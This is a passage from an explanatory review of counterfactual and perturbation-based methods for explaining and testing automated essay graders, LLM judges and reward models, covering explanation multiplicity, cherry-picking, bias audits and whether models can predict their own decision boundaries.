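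In principle, then, a provider could list every explanation and avoid choosing among them, but that can take too long. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) studies very simple machines that read a string of characters and accept or reject it. Finding one explanation for such a machine's decision is quick. But if a decision has *m* change sets of two features each, with no feature in common, it has 2^*m* sufficient sets, which is 1,024 for ten pairs and over a million for twenty. In one of the paper's tests, on rejected strings of up to 1,000 characters, the runs that hit the ten-minute limit had already found about 52,000 sufficient sets on average. Many other runs finished within seconds, so the number of sets isn't always this large.

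For richer systems, even one explanation can be hard to find. Geibinger and colleagues prove that several versions of the contrastive problem in ordinary propositional logic are among the hardest in a class that computer scientists believe lies beyond NP. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise finds the main forms of counterfactual generally intractable, except in restricted settings such as yes-or-no features. An essay given to a language model doesn't come with a list of features. If every word position counts as a feature with thousands of possible replacements, listing all the explanations is impractical.

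Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest instead reporting the share of sufficient sets in which each feature occurs. In the example, claims score 1, and length and errors score 0.5 each. This avoids favouring one explanation, and it correctly suggests that claims matter most here. However, calculating these shares still requires the full list of sufficient sets, or a good approximation to it, and the student can't tell from them what to do.

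### Explanations chosen by one side

The provider therefore usually chooses which of the many correct explanations of an essay grade a student gets. The provider of the toy grader has an obvious reason to prefer "one more supported claim", which sounds like good teaching, to "100 more words", which reveals that the grader rewards padding. By always giving the first explanation, the provider could hide the flaw from every student without saying anything false.

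*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of selection, cherry-picking, as showing one explanation although another ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and the best of these is that a man earning €28,000 would have got the loan. Rather than admit this, the bank announces afterwards that it ranks explanations by distance on rescaled features. The best explanation is then that a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 would have got the loan, because its distance is 1.025, against 1.044 for the man. Both criteria are standard, so the switch looks innocent. The toy grader's provider could do the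 same by changing 120 words to 80.

Hinns and colleagues find that an auditor can rarely detect cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. Switching between legitimate settings often changes explanations' scores on the usual quality measures more than cherry-picking does.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) say in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that having many correct explanations for one decision matters when the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. A teacher who uses an automated grader on practice essays mostly wants what the student wants, but in a dispute over a grade, the provider has a decision to defend. On a standard German credit dataset with only 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant, with no principled way to choose among them. They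 conclude that such explanations can't serve their legal purposes, partly because a complicated model has no single true reason for its decision.

Many counterfactual explanations of one grade can all be true, and anyone who can resubmit the altered essay can check one. The check can't show whether the provider knew of a more damaging explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the provider's explanations and test the system directly, and this conclusion holds even if the explanations are true. They concede that her tests may look a lot like explanation algorithms, but she designs them herself. For example, she could pad an essay with repetition and see whether the grade goes up.

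A provider could also tamper with the grader so that its explanations mislead. Common search programs start from the original case and improve it in small steps until no small step helps, so the change they find may be much larger than necessary. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this weakness. In their loan example, rejected men and women seem to need equally large changes to get the loan. But if someone first adds half a year to a man's age, the same search finds a much smaller change that would get him the loan. An auditor who relied on explanations of the unaltered cases would conclude that the model treated both sexes alike.

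The hidden adjustment shrank the average change required of the favoured group by a factor of between 1.8 and 20.1 across two datasets and four search methods. The manipulated models were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the originals. One defence Slack and colleagues found was to start one of the searches from a randomly altered version of the case. This reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2, though the model in that test was only 75 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent for an unmodified one. Using fewer features or a smaller network also reduced the advantage.

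The attacker deliberately sabotaged models that read tables of numbers, and knew in advance which search methods to target. This is not evidence that any provider of essay graders does the same. But an honest provider has a milder version of the problem, because a step-by-step search can miss the smallest edit.

### When explainers or graders disagree

The choice of software can matter as much as the choice of distance. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten counterfactual algorithms giving widely different explanations for the same loan applicant. In education, the best-known comparison is *Evaluating the Explainers* by Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022). They trained neural networks to predict from click records whether students would pass five online courses, then applied five explanation methods to 100 students in each course. The resulting feature importance scores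 clustered by method rather than by course, meaning that scores from the same method were generally more alike than scores for the same course.

The differences could change what a tutor does. On a signal-processing course, LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's predictions for inputs close to one student's data, gave importance only to the second half of the course. CEM, a contrastive method, also identified behaviour in the first week as important. A tutor who relied on LIME might therefore step in too late.

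These networks predicted results from clicks and didn't grade any work, so the finding applies to essay graders only by analogy. The methods also address somewhat different questions, even the two counterfactual ones. DiCE searches for small changes that would alter the prediction, while CEM, as the team used it, searches for what must stay absent for the prediction to hold, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was wrong. The five methods also agreed in part, since their top-five lists contained 13 different features and complete disagreement would have produced 25. Still, a student who receives a list of "important factors" is unlikely to know which question it addresses.

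The discussion so far has assumed one fixed grader, but a provider could often have built another that agrees with human markers just as well. Statisticians call a group of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's.

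Suppose a rival to the toy grader agrees with human markers equally well but starts from 1.6 instead of 1.0 and gives 0.002 for each word and 1.1 for each supported claim, with the same penalty for errors. It also gives the 300-word essay a 3.0, but another 100 words would raise the grade only to 3.2. The advice to write 100 more words therefore works for the first grader but not for the rival, though both gave the essay the same grade. If the essay had 500 words, with one claim and six errors as before, the first grader would give it 4.0 and the rival 3.4.

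*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) separates the same two cases: equally accurate models can reach the same result for conflicting reasons, or they can reach different results. Both occur in real models. Bordt and colleagues took counterfactuals that worked on one credit model and tested them on a second model that had reached the same decision. For a typical applicant, fewer than half still worked. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the second case as a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase coined by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas in 2022, because someone refused by one model can point to an equally accurate one that would have accepted them.

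The largest test of how disagreement between models affects decisions in practice is somewhat reassuring. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on slightly different past data to score applicants to a selective American university. The models used the same features and performed about equally well, but they put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even where the models disagreed substantially.

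But the officers could see the whole application and used the score only as a rough guide. When a grader's mark goes straight onto a student's record, nobody is there to correct for the difference.

### Ways of limiting the choice

One remedy is to show several different counterfactuals, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested might often help more than showing only the closest one. This works well for the toy grader, because a student who hears about both the words and the claim learns more than a student who hears about only one of them, and can choose the change that suits them. But when there are more than 100 candidates, someone still has to choose which few to show.

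Barocas and colleagues also warn that each extra explanation reveals more of the model. A student who knows that the toy grader is a weighted sum of three features needs only three suitably different essays that score exactly 3.5 to work out every combination that earns a 4. A language model is far harder to reconstruct, but template sellers could use the edits without reconstructing it.

Fixing the distance measure in advance would stop a provider from tailoring it to an awkward case. Hinns and colleagues favour standard, reproducible procedures of this sort over attempts to catch cherry-picking afterwards. The provider would have to fix the numbers as well as the formula. If the formula only requires dividing by the median absolute deviation, the weight of words relative to claims isn't settled until the batch of essays is in. The provider would also have to fix the search program and its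 random seed, since a different seed can produce a different edit. It could still choose, from the start, a measure that usually keeps padding out of the explanations, but critics could then argue about one published measure instead of thousands of separate explanations.

The student could also choose the foil. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about loans: a borrower who wants a low interest rate learns little from hearing how to qualify for a high one. Suppose the toy grader awards a 5 from 4.5 upwards, the essay has no word limit, and adding one supported claim counts as the same distance as adding 120 words. The nearest change that earns a 4 is still 100 more words. To earn a 5, the student would need either 300 more words (a distance of 2.5) or two more supported claims (a distance of 2). A student who needs a 5 for a university place should therefore look for more evidence,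 whereas an explanation of how to get a 4 would have suggested adding words.

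## Changing one quality of the work at a time

When a search program picks the edits, they often mix several changes or exploit a quirk of the grader. A tester can instead choose one quality from the rubric, such as spelling, make it worse in an essay while leaving everything else alone, and see how far the score falls. Because the tester chooses the edit before seeing any results, there is less room to pick a flattering explanation afterwards. The test also addresses whether the grader responds to the rubric criteria at all, which teachers are likely to ask.

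Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, compared the essay rubrics of four English tests (IELTS, TOEFL, TOEIC and PTE Academic) with that of ELLIPSE, a research collection of essays by school-age learners of English. All five rubrics emphasise accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation.

The team then made eight altered versions of each essay. For accuracy, GPT-4 Turbo corrected all the errors in one version, and simple programs damaged three others by misspelling 30 percent of the words in half the sentences, putting subject–verb agreement errors into half the sentences, or swapping words around. For complexity, GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the corrected essay twice, once with more advanced vocabulary and sentences and once with plainer ones. For organisation, a program shuffled the sentences within each paragraph in one version and across the whole essay in another.

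The effect of an edit *o* is the average change in score over the test set *T*:

Δ(*o*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ [*S*(*o*(*t*)) − *S*(*t*)], summed over every essay *t* in *T*

Here *S*(*t*) is the grader's score for the original essay and *S*(*o*(*t*)) its score for the altered one. An essay that drops from 3.0 to 2.5 contributes −0.5.

The test set had 1,100 essays from TOEFL11, a collection of real TOEFL scripts from 2006 and 2007, and 2,568 from ELLIPSE. Some graders were fine-tuned language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). The others were LLMs, which received the rubric but no marked examples in the zero-shot condition. Human markers had sorted the TOEFL11 essays only into low, medium and high, so the fine-tuned models learned to give each essay a probability for each level. Wang and colleagues converted these probabilities into a score from 1 to 5 by counting low as 1, medium as 3 and high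 as 5 and taking the weighted average.

### Good agreement without attention to order

These are the results for four of the graders on TOEFL11. The first row gives agreement with human markers, and the other rows give the average change in score.

| | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | Llama 3 70B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWK with human markers | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.380 | 0.390 |
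| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Spelling errors added | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Agreement errors added | −0.22 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Words swapped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −0.41 |
| Language made more complex | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
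| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

BERT agreed with the human markers far better than GPT-4 did, yet shuffling every sentence in an essay barely changed the score BERT gave it. An explanation of a low BERT score could have cited weak organisation, and most teachers would have found that plausible, but putting the same sentences in a better order would almost certainly not have raised the score. This is probably because BERT was trained on real essays, and candidates don't write their sentences in random order, so nothing in its training would have linked disorder to a low mark.

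The contrast was smaller on ELLIPSE. Shuffling the whole essay lowered the average score by 0.02 with BERT, 0.07 with DeBERTa and 0.10 with RoBERTa, against about 0.2 with GPT-4. A grader could also combine agreement with sensitivity to order. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a few hundred marked essays, its agreement rose to roughly BERT's level. In four of the five fine-tuned versions they tested on ELLIPSE, shuffling within paragraphs still lowered the average score by 0.09 to 0.18. In the fifth, trained on 200 essays, the average rose by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

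The paper's term for the match between score changes and the rubric, "rationale alignment", is generous, because the test checks only whether scores move in the expected direction. It does not compare the size of the change with what human markers would have taken off. Nobody knows whether 0.29 is the right penalty for a completely shuffled essay, though it looks lenient. Some of the expected directions are also debatable. In the paper's example of a more complex rewrite, a student who wants to open "my own personal store" instead plans to "inaugurate my own boutique" and calls it an emporium. A good marker might have lowered the score for this, but Llama 3 70B's average rose nearly twice as much for rewrites of this kind as for correcting all the errors.

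Wang and colleagues also checked whether the edits showed up in written feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, now with three marked examples in its prompt, scored and commented on 200 ELLIPSE essays and one altered version of each. Three graduate students in linguistics then compared the two sets of comments without seeing the essays. For each pair, they answered a question such as which feedback mentions spelling errors more clearly or more often, and could reply that the two were similar or that they weren't sure. There were 25 pairs for each kind of edit. The majority picked out the altered essay in 100 percent of pairs for more complex language, 80 percent for swapped words, 68 percent for added misspellings, 32 percent for simpler language and 20 percent for whole-essay shuffling.

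Shuffling lowered GPT-4's scores on average but usually didn't change its comments in any recognisable way. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 also gave plenty of advice about organisation on the originals, since learners' essays tend to be loosely organised. Such comments may well be true of both versions, but they don't show how the shuffling affected the score.

### Newer graders

These results date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3. The best prompted models now agree with human markers much better, as the figures from Rangel and Davalos show, but agreement does not measure sensitivity to particular qualities, and results from one model may not hold for the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. It recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule,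 and in its own test a set of 20 was enough to detect four of the five shifts. A provider could do the same with a fixed set of altered essays.

Walsh and Ivan ran comparable edits on a more recent grader, a GPT-5-based system that scores written answers to workplace and classroom dilemmas. They replaced, deleted or inserted characters at random. Altering 30 percent of characters makes a text barely legible, but it lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. Altering 40 percent lowered it to 2.24. They also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers at different reading levels, and the average ranged from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most difficult. The developers wanted this low sensitivity to writing quality because the test is meant to measure skills like collaboration, not writing, but the same figures would be alarming for a TOEFL grader.

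Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the essay answers the question, which most teachers would put first, because they held that nobody can change an essay's content without also changing its language. Walsh and Ivan avoided this problem by keeping the answer and changing the question. Answers averaged 1.69 when paired with a question about a different skill and 2.38 when paired with another question about the same skill. Since the wording of the answers was identical, language can't explain the loss. The difference between the two averages suggests that the system gives partial credit for showing the right skill in answer to the wrong question.

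Other tests of LLM judges are less encouraging, though they involve smaller models or other kinds of work. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of chatbot replies, one meant to satisfy a rubric item and the other to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged them. It accepted the reply meant to satisfy the item and rejected the other in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, and did the reverse in 17.8 percent.

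*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered the contribution, soundness or presentation of research papers and had an LLM review them. The overall rating fell by 0.04 to 0.07 on a 1-to-10 scale. Altering soundness left the average soundness score unchanged to two decimal places, while the contribution score fell by 0.02. Either the LLM overlooked how the changes weakened the papers or they weakened them only slightly, and score changes alone can't distinguish the two.

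### Changing what should not matter

The method also applies to qualities that are irrelevant to what the test measures. Changing one of them should not affect the score, and any consistent change in the score is a fault.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in informal language ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides"), and in phrasing typical of second-language writers. Two LLMs marked every version out of 10, with instructions to grade only the content, including "Do NOT penalize for informal language or non-standard English."

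In mathematics and programming the rewriting made little difference. The essays lost marks under every condition:

| Essay rewritten with | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Second-language phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The models are from 2024, and there were only 20 essays per condition, all written by the researchers. Jadhav and colleagues also assume that the rewriting left the content intact, which is more plausible for an equation than for an argument, since an argument can lose precision when put into slang. They had no human markers grade the rewritten essays under the same instructions, so part of the loss in score might be deserved. Humans may not be much better at ignoring style. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2018 study in which raters gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors.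 Still, a little lost precision is unlikely to explain a loss of almost two points out of ten, and telling the models to ignore style evidently wasn't enough.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, studied second-language writing without editing the essays. They asked GPT-4o to guess from each essay whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and had it score the essay in a separate session. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the topic. On some topics, its scores for non-native writers were further from the human scores when it had correctly identified them as non-native. Signs of a second language might distort the marking, but essays with many such signs are also the easiest to identify and perhaps the hardest to mark. Comparing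 different students' essays can't separate these two explanations.

The evidence on dialect comes from texts shorter than essays. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in standard American English and African American English on various traits. In 83.3 percent of instances, the African American English tweets received the lowest scores on positive traits more often than the standard American English tweets did. An essay grader could easily have the same bias, but the study did not test essays or use rubric criteria.

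Testing the effect of a student's identity is simpler, since the tester can leave the essay alone and change only the description of its author. The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an early test by Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave the same writing lower scores when the prompt mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing school. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores, so some of the differences may have come from earlier prompts.

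Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, did this on a larger scale for feedback. They had four models comment on 600 eighth-grade essays and included a sentence describing the student in the prompt. When that sentence mentioned race, a disability or English-learner status, the comments often contained more praise and less substantial criticism of the same essay. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Emily, had smaller and less consistent effects. They didn't measure scores, but a student who gets less criticism may have less to work with when revising.

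Names affect models' judgements in some settings. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) found that models rank students' expected competence by name, often placing East Asian names above white ones, but the models were given no work to mark. The name may matter much less when a model is given a full application. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models more than 40,000 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Their method could detect bias, because it picked up disparities they had planted.

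They also found that the models nearly always recognised a test whose purpose was obvious, and that their preference for whichever candidate came first was as large as any demographic effect. Anyone who tests an essay grader this way should therefore vary the order and make the test look like ordinary marking.

Length is harder to classify, since a longer essay usually says more. Across the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested, the median correlation between score and length was 0.42, against 0.73 for human scores. The median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points above the human markers and the longest fifth 0.78 points below them. These results and Walsh and Ivan's padding tests count against the common suspicion that LLM graders simply reward length. But a correlation across different essays doesn't show how much models or humans respond to length itself.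 To measure that, someone would have to lengthen and shorten the same essays and have both models and humans mark them.

### The same method for reward models

A reward model grades the output of other AI systems. It reads a question and an answer and returns a numerical score, which developers use to train chatbots. A score like 1.7 means little by itself, so it is natural to explain why one answer to a question scored higher than another. But two answers can differ in hundreds of ways.

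In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) test a reward model by editing one answer in a comparison at a time. They list 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, relevance and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the words in an answer that bear on it, then rewrites the answer around those words to make the preferred answer worse in that respect or the rejected one better. The reward model then scores the altered answer, which they call a counterfactual if the preference flips and a semifactual if it doesn't. The share of comparisons that flip when GPT-4o changes a given attribute measures how much the reward model's preferences depend on that attribute.

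Semifactuals would be useful for grades too. A student about to spend the evening proofreading would want to know that the toy grader would still give the corrected essay a 3.

Jiang and colleagues could partly check the method against known facts. One of their three main reward models was trained on examples of harmful and harmless answers, and its preferences among such answers did depend most on harmlessness and related attributes. The method also showed that two models agreed on a verdict for different reasons. Both preferred an answer that withheld private details about the owner of a phone number. Making that answer less appropriate in tone, less relevant or less assertive was enough to flip one model's preference, while only changes to sensitivity and informativeness flipped the other's.

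The method also revealed an odd defect in how some models judge tone. GPT-4o sometimes made a polite reply like "What do you mean?" less appropriate by inserting "the hell". In 110 such pairs, the three smaller models preferred the rude version between 51 and 75 percent of the time. Two larger models, then among the best available, preferred it 30 and 15 percent of the time. These pairs are better evidence than most of the edits, because adding two words changes little besides the tone.

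A preference between two answers is harder to reverse when the answers are long. Jiang and colleagues could reverse the preference both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the rejected one for 69 and 80 percent of comparisons in two collections of short answers, but for only 33 percent in a collection where answers ran to about 800 words. School essays are closer in length to the long answers, so changing one quality of an essay may often not affect its grade.

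### Edits that change several qualities

All of this depends on each edit changing only the quality it is meant to change, and few do. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each rewrite matched its source in meaning, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that a language model represents the two texts identically. On TOEFL11, corrected essays scored 0.935, simplified ones 0.816 and more complex ones 0.760. In the more complex version of the "emporium" essay, for example, that word suggests a somewhat different kind of shop from the one the student meant.

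The simplified essays were also shorter, by about one standard deviation of essay length on TOEFL11. This could partly explain why BERT's scores dropped by an average of 0.69 for simpler language. GPT-4 Turbo had instructions to keep the length the same, but plain sentences tend to use fewer words.

When GPT-4 Turbo corrected the errors in students' essays, measured vocabulary sophistication fell by 1.5 standard deviations, although the model had mostly kept the students' words. The measure counts rare words as sophisticated, and misspelt words are very rare, so the drop probably reflects the measure more than the essays. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem when they degraded essays to study a grader's internals. A version meant to have only worse spelling and punctuation had also lost its capital letters.

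In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that edits to text always change more than the quality being tested, so their effects need a baseline. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer 14.1 percent of the time, so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. They propose pairing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, and counting only the difference between their effects. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The same procedure did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

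This objection is strongest against methods that count flips, because random instability produces flips too. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 15 random changes to each answer, with no attribute in mind. For the preferred answers, at least one random change flipped the preference in 64 to 86 percent of comparisons, about as often as the targeted changes did (76 to 83 percent), though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the random changes altered the meaning more. Random changes to the rejected answers rarely flipped the preference. In the collection of helpful and unhelpful answers, they did so in 23 percent of comparisons, against 98 percent for targeted improvements. An edit that raises a grade is therefore better evidence about the grader than one that lowers it, since almost any careless change can make a good answer worse, but improving a poor answer usually takes the right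 kind of change.

Wang and colleagues average signed changes, so random variation largely cancels over 1,100 essays, but systematic side effects remain. If a grader tends to score GPT-4's prose higher, that will raise the score of every GPT-4 rewrite, whatever quality the rewrite was meant to change. None of the eight edits was a neutral paraphrase, which could have measured this effect. The shuffling results are safer because shuffling keeps every sentence and doesn't change the length. BERT's near-zero response to shuffling is therefore the study's most secure finding, since a side effect could have hidden a real response only by raising scores by almost exactly the amount that response lowered them.

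### From the average to one student's grade

An average effect describes the grader's behaviour over a whole set of essays, but a student wants to know about one essay. The effect on that essay can differ from the average even when the edit changes only the intended quality.

An average change near zero could mean that scores barely moved, or that gains and losses cancelled out. Wang and colleagues' published intervals allow a rough check. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the changes after whole-essay shuffling had a standard deviation of about 0.1 with BERT and 0.3 with GPT-4. BERT's average is therefore not the result of many large gains and losses cancelling out. GPT-4's average loss was 0.29 points, but it gave marks in half points, so no single essay can have lost that amount. Its average and spread would fit a pattern in which about half the essays kept their score, two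 in five lost half a point and the rest lost a whole point.

Because of cut scores, the same correction can change one essay's grade but not another's. Correcting six errors always adds 0.3 to the toy grader's score, which leaves the 300-word essay at a 3. But an essay with 360 words and otherwise the same figures goes from 3.3 to 3.6 and becomes a 4. Errors therefore explain why the second essay missed a 4 but not why the first did, even though the grader treats errors the same way in both. An essay with no errors to correct would gain nothing.

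The obvious remedy is to make the eight altered versions from the student's own essay and grade those. Jiang and colleagues do something similar when they rank the 15 attributes separately for each comparison. They then pick the comparisons whose rankings best match the overall pattern as typical examples, which is useful only because many comparisons don't match it closely. With a single essay, the tester can't average across essays to remove noise, so they would also need a few paraphrases of similar size and several runs of the grader on each version. That comes to perhaps a few dozen runs, which is practical for a disputed grade but probably too many for every piece of homework.

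Even then, changing one quality at a time can miss edits that change the grade only in combination. Under the 350-word limit, for example, neither correcting the errors nor adding words raised the toy grader's essay to a 4, but doing both did. To find such cases, the tester also has to try the edits in pairs, and eight edits make at most 28 pairs.

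## Asking the grader what would have changed its mark

A tester who changes one quality at a time has to decide in advance which qualities to try. When the grader is a large language model, it is easier to ask the grader to rewrite an essay it gave a 3 so that it would have given it a 4. Researchers call the result a self-generated counterfactual. Producing one takes one extra prompt and no access to the grader's internals, and the result usually reads like normal writing, unlike many of the edits that a search program finds.

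To explain what would have changed its mark, a grading model needs to know which essays it would itself give a different mark, such as a 4. This is harder than writing a better essay, which only requires knowing what better essays look like.

### Why the rewrite needs a fresh grade

The rewrite is only a prediction of what would change the mark until the grader has marked it. The grader has to do this in a new session, where it sees the original instructions and the rewritten essay but not its earlier mark or the request for a rewrite. In the old conversation, the model has just written the essay to earn a 4, so if it then awards a 4, it may only be staying consistent with what came before. The student wants to know how the grader would mark the essay without that history.

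Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much a model's answer to its own rewritten input depends on seeing the earlier conversation. They asked seven open models to alter an input so that their answer would become a given target, then had each model answer the altered version with and without that conversation in view. When the task was to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the target answer for 99 percent of its rewrites with the conversation in view and 67 percent without it. On school maths problems, a Mistral model's rate fell from 86 percent to 0 when the conversation was removed.

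In one of the maths examples, the Llama model was asked to change a problem about a box of sweets so that the answer became 25. It raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the new problem afresh, it answered 26.

Seeing the earlier exchange can also make a model less likely to give its rewrite the target answer. On one-sentence film reviews, a DeepSeek model gave the target answer to 54 percent of its rewrites when the exchange was in its context and 92 percent when it wasn't. Because the effect can go either way, no fixed correction can make up for it when the mark comes from the same conversation.

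Contrastive questions can shift essay marks too. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, mark a standard collection of American school essays. In one condition, before settling on a mark, the models had to explain why the essay should not get the next mark down or the next mark up. Agreement with human markers rose from a QWK of 0.430 to 0.462 for DeepSeek and from 0.446 to 0.473 for Qwen. Asking only about the lower mark raised it further, to 0.471 and 0.506, apparently because both models marked too harshly and this question made them look for strengths. This helps if the aim is better marks, but it also means that a grader that has just answered "why not a 4?" is in effect slightly different from the one that gave the 3.

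As in any test on a single essay, the grader needs to mark both the original and the rewrite several times. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls makes a model's mark more stable but no more accurate. Stability is enough here because the student is asking what this grader would have done, not whether it would have been right.

### A test with a known boundary

Regrading shows whether a rewrite is valid, but not whether a much smaller change would have worked, because nobody can grade every possible version of an essay. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks so small that a model could classify every possible input. In the income task, the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from their age and level of education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920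 possible people. In the other two tasks, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 possible houses), and whether a patient had heart disease, given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 possible patients).

Once a model has judged all 1,920 people, researchers know its exact decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one answer and inputs that get the other. They know this even if the model is wrong about real incomes.

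For every input, the team then asked the model to revise the data so that its answer would change. A revision counted as valid if the model gave the other answer to it in a new context. To measure distance, they took the change in each feature as a share of that feature's full range, and averaged over the *p* features:

*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) × Σ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / rangeₖ

Making a 30-year-old 46 covers about a fifth of the range of ages, so with education unchanged the distance is about 0.10. The excess distance is the part of this that wasn't needed:

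excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z′*) − *d*(*z*, *z*\*)

where *z*\* is the nearest input that gets the other answer. If the model's answer would already have changed at 33, the minimal edit has a distance of about 0.02 and the excess is about 0.08. The team averaged this over valid revisions only.

They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3 under two conditions. In the first, they only asked for a revision; in the second, they asked for the smallest change that would work, explained the distance formula, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. In the table, validity is averaged over all seven models, and excess distance is for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

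| Task | Validity: plain request | Validity: smallest change | o3's excess distance: plain request | o3's excess distance: smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

With the plain request, the models' edits nearly always changed their own answer, but the edits were larger than necessary. When o3 had to make a cheap house expensive, in 46 percent of cases it returned the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum value for every other feature. This edit is valid, but anyone could have suggested it without knowing anything about o3.

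When the team asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed edits too small to cross the decision boundary. On the income task, the share of valid edits ranged from 10 percent for one of the DeepSeek models to 67 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Across all models and tasks, the models found an exact minimal edit in 2.9 percent of cases with the plain request and 14.9 percent when told to keep the change small. Only about 28 percent of the edits in the second condition were valid, so roughly half of the valid ones were as small as possible. But nobody could have told these apart from the failed edits without regrading.

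### Why the models missed

Most of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid edits can't be explained by its answers changing unpredictably with the wording of the question. Mayne and colleagues asked the model the income question in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of its invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50.

The models might also have been bad at working out which change was smallest. To check, the team gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. Over 1,000 trials, the four models without built-in reasoning were right 58 to 72 percent of the time, the DeepSeek models about 99 percent, and o3 every time. Poor arithmetic may have hurt some models' results, but it can't explain why, on every task, fewer than half of o3's smallest-change edits were valid.

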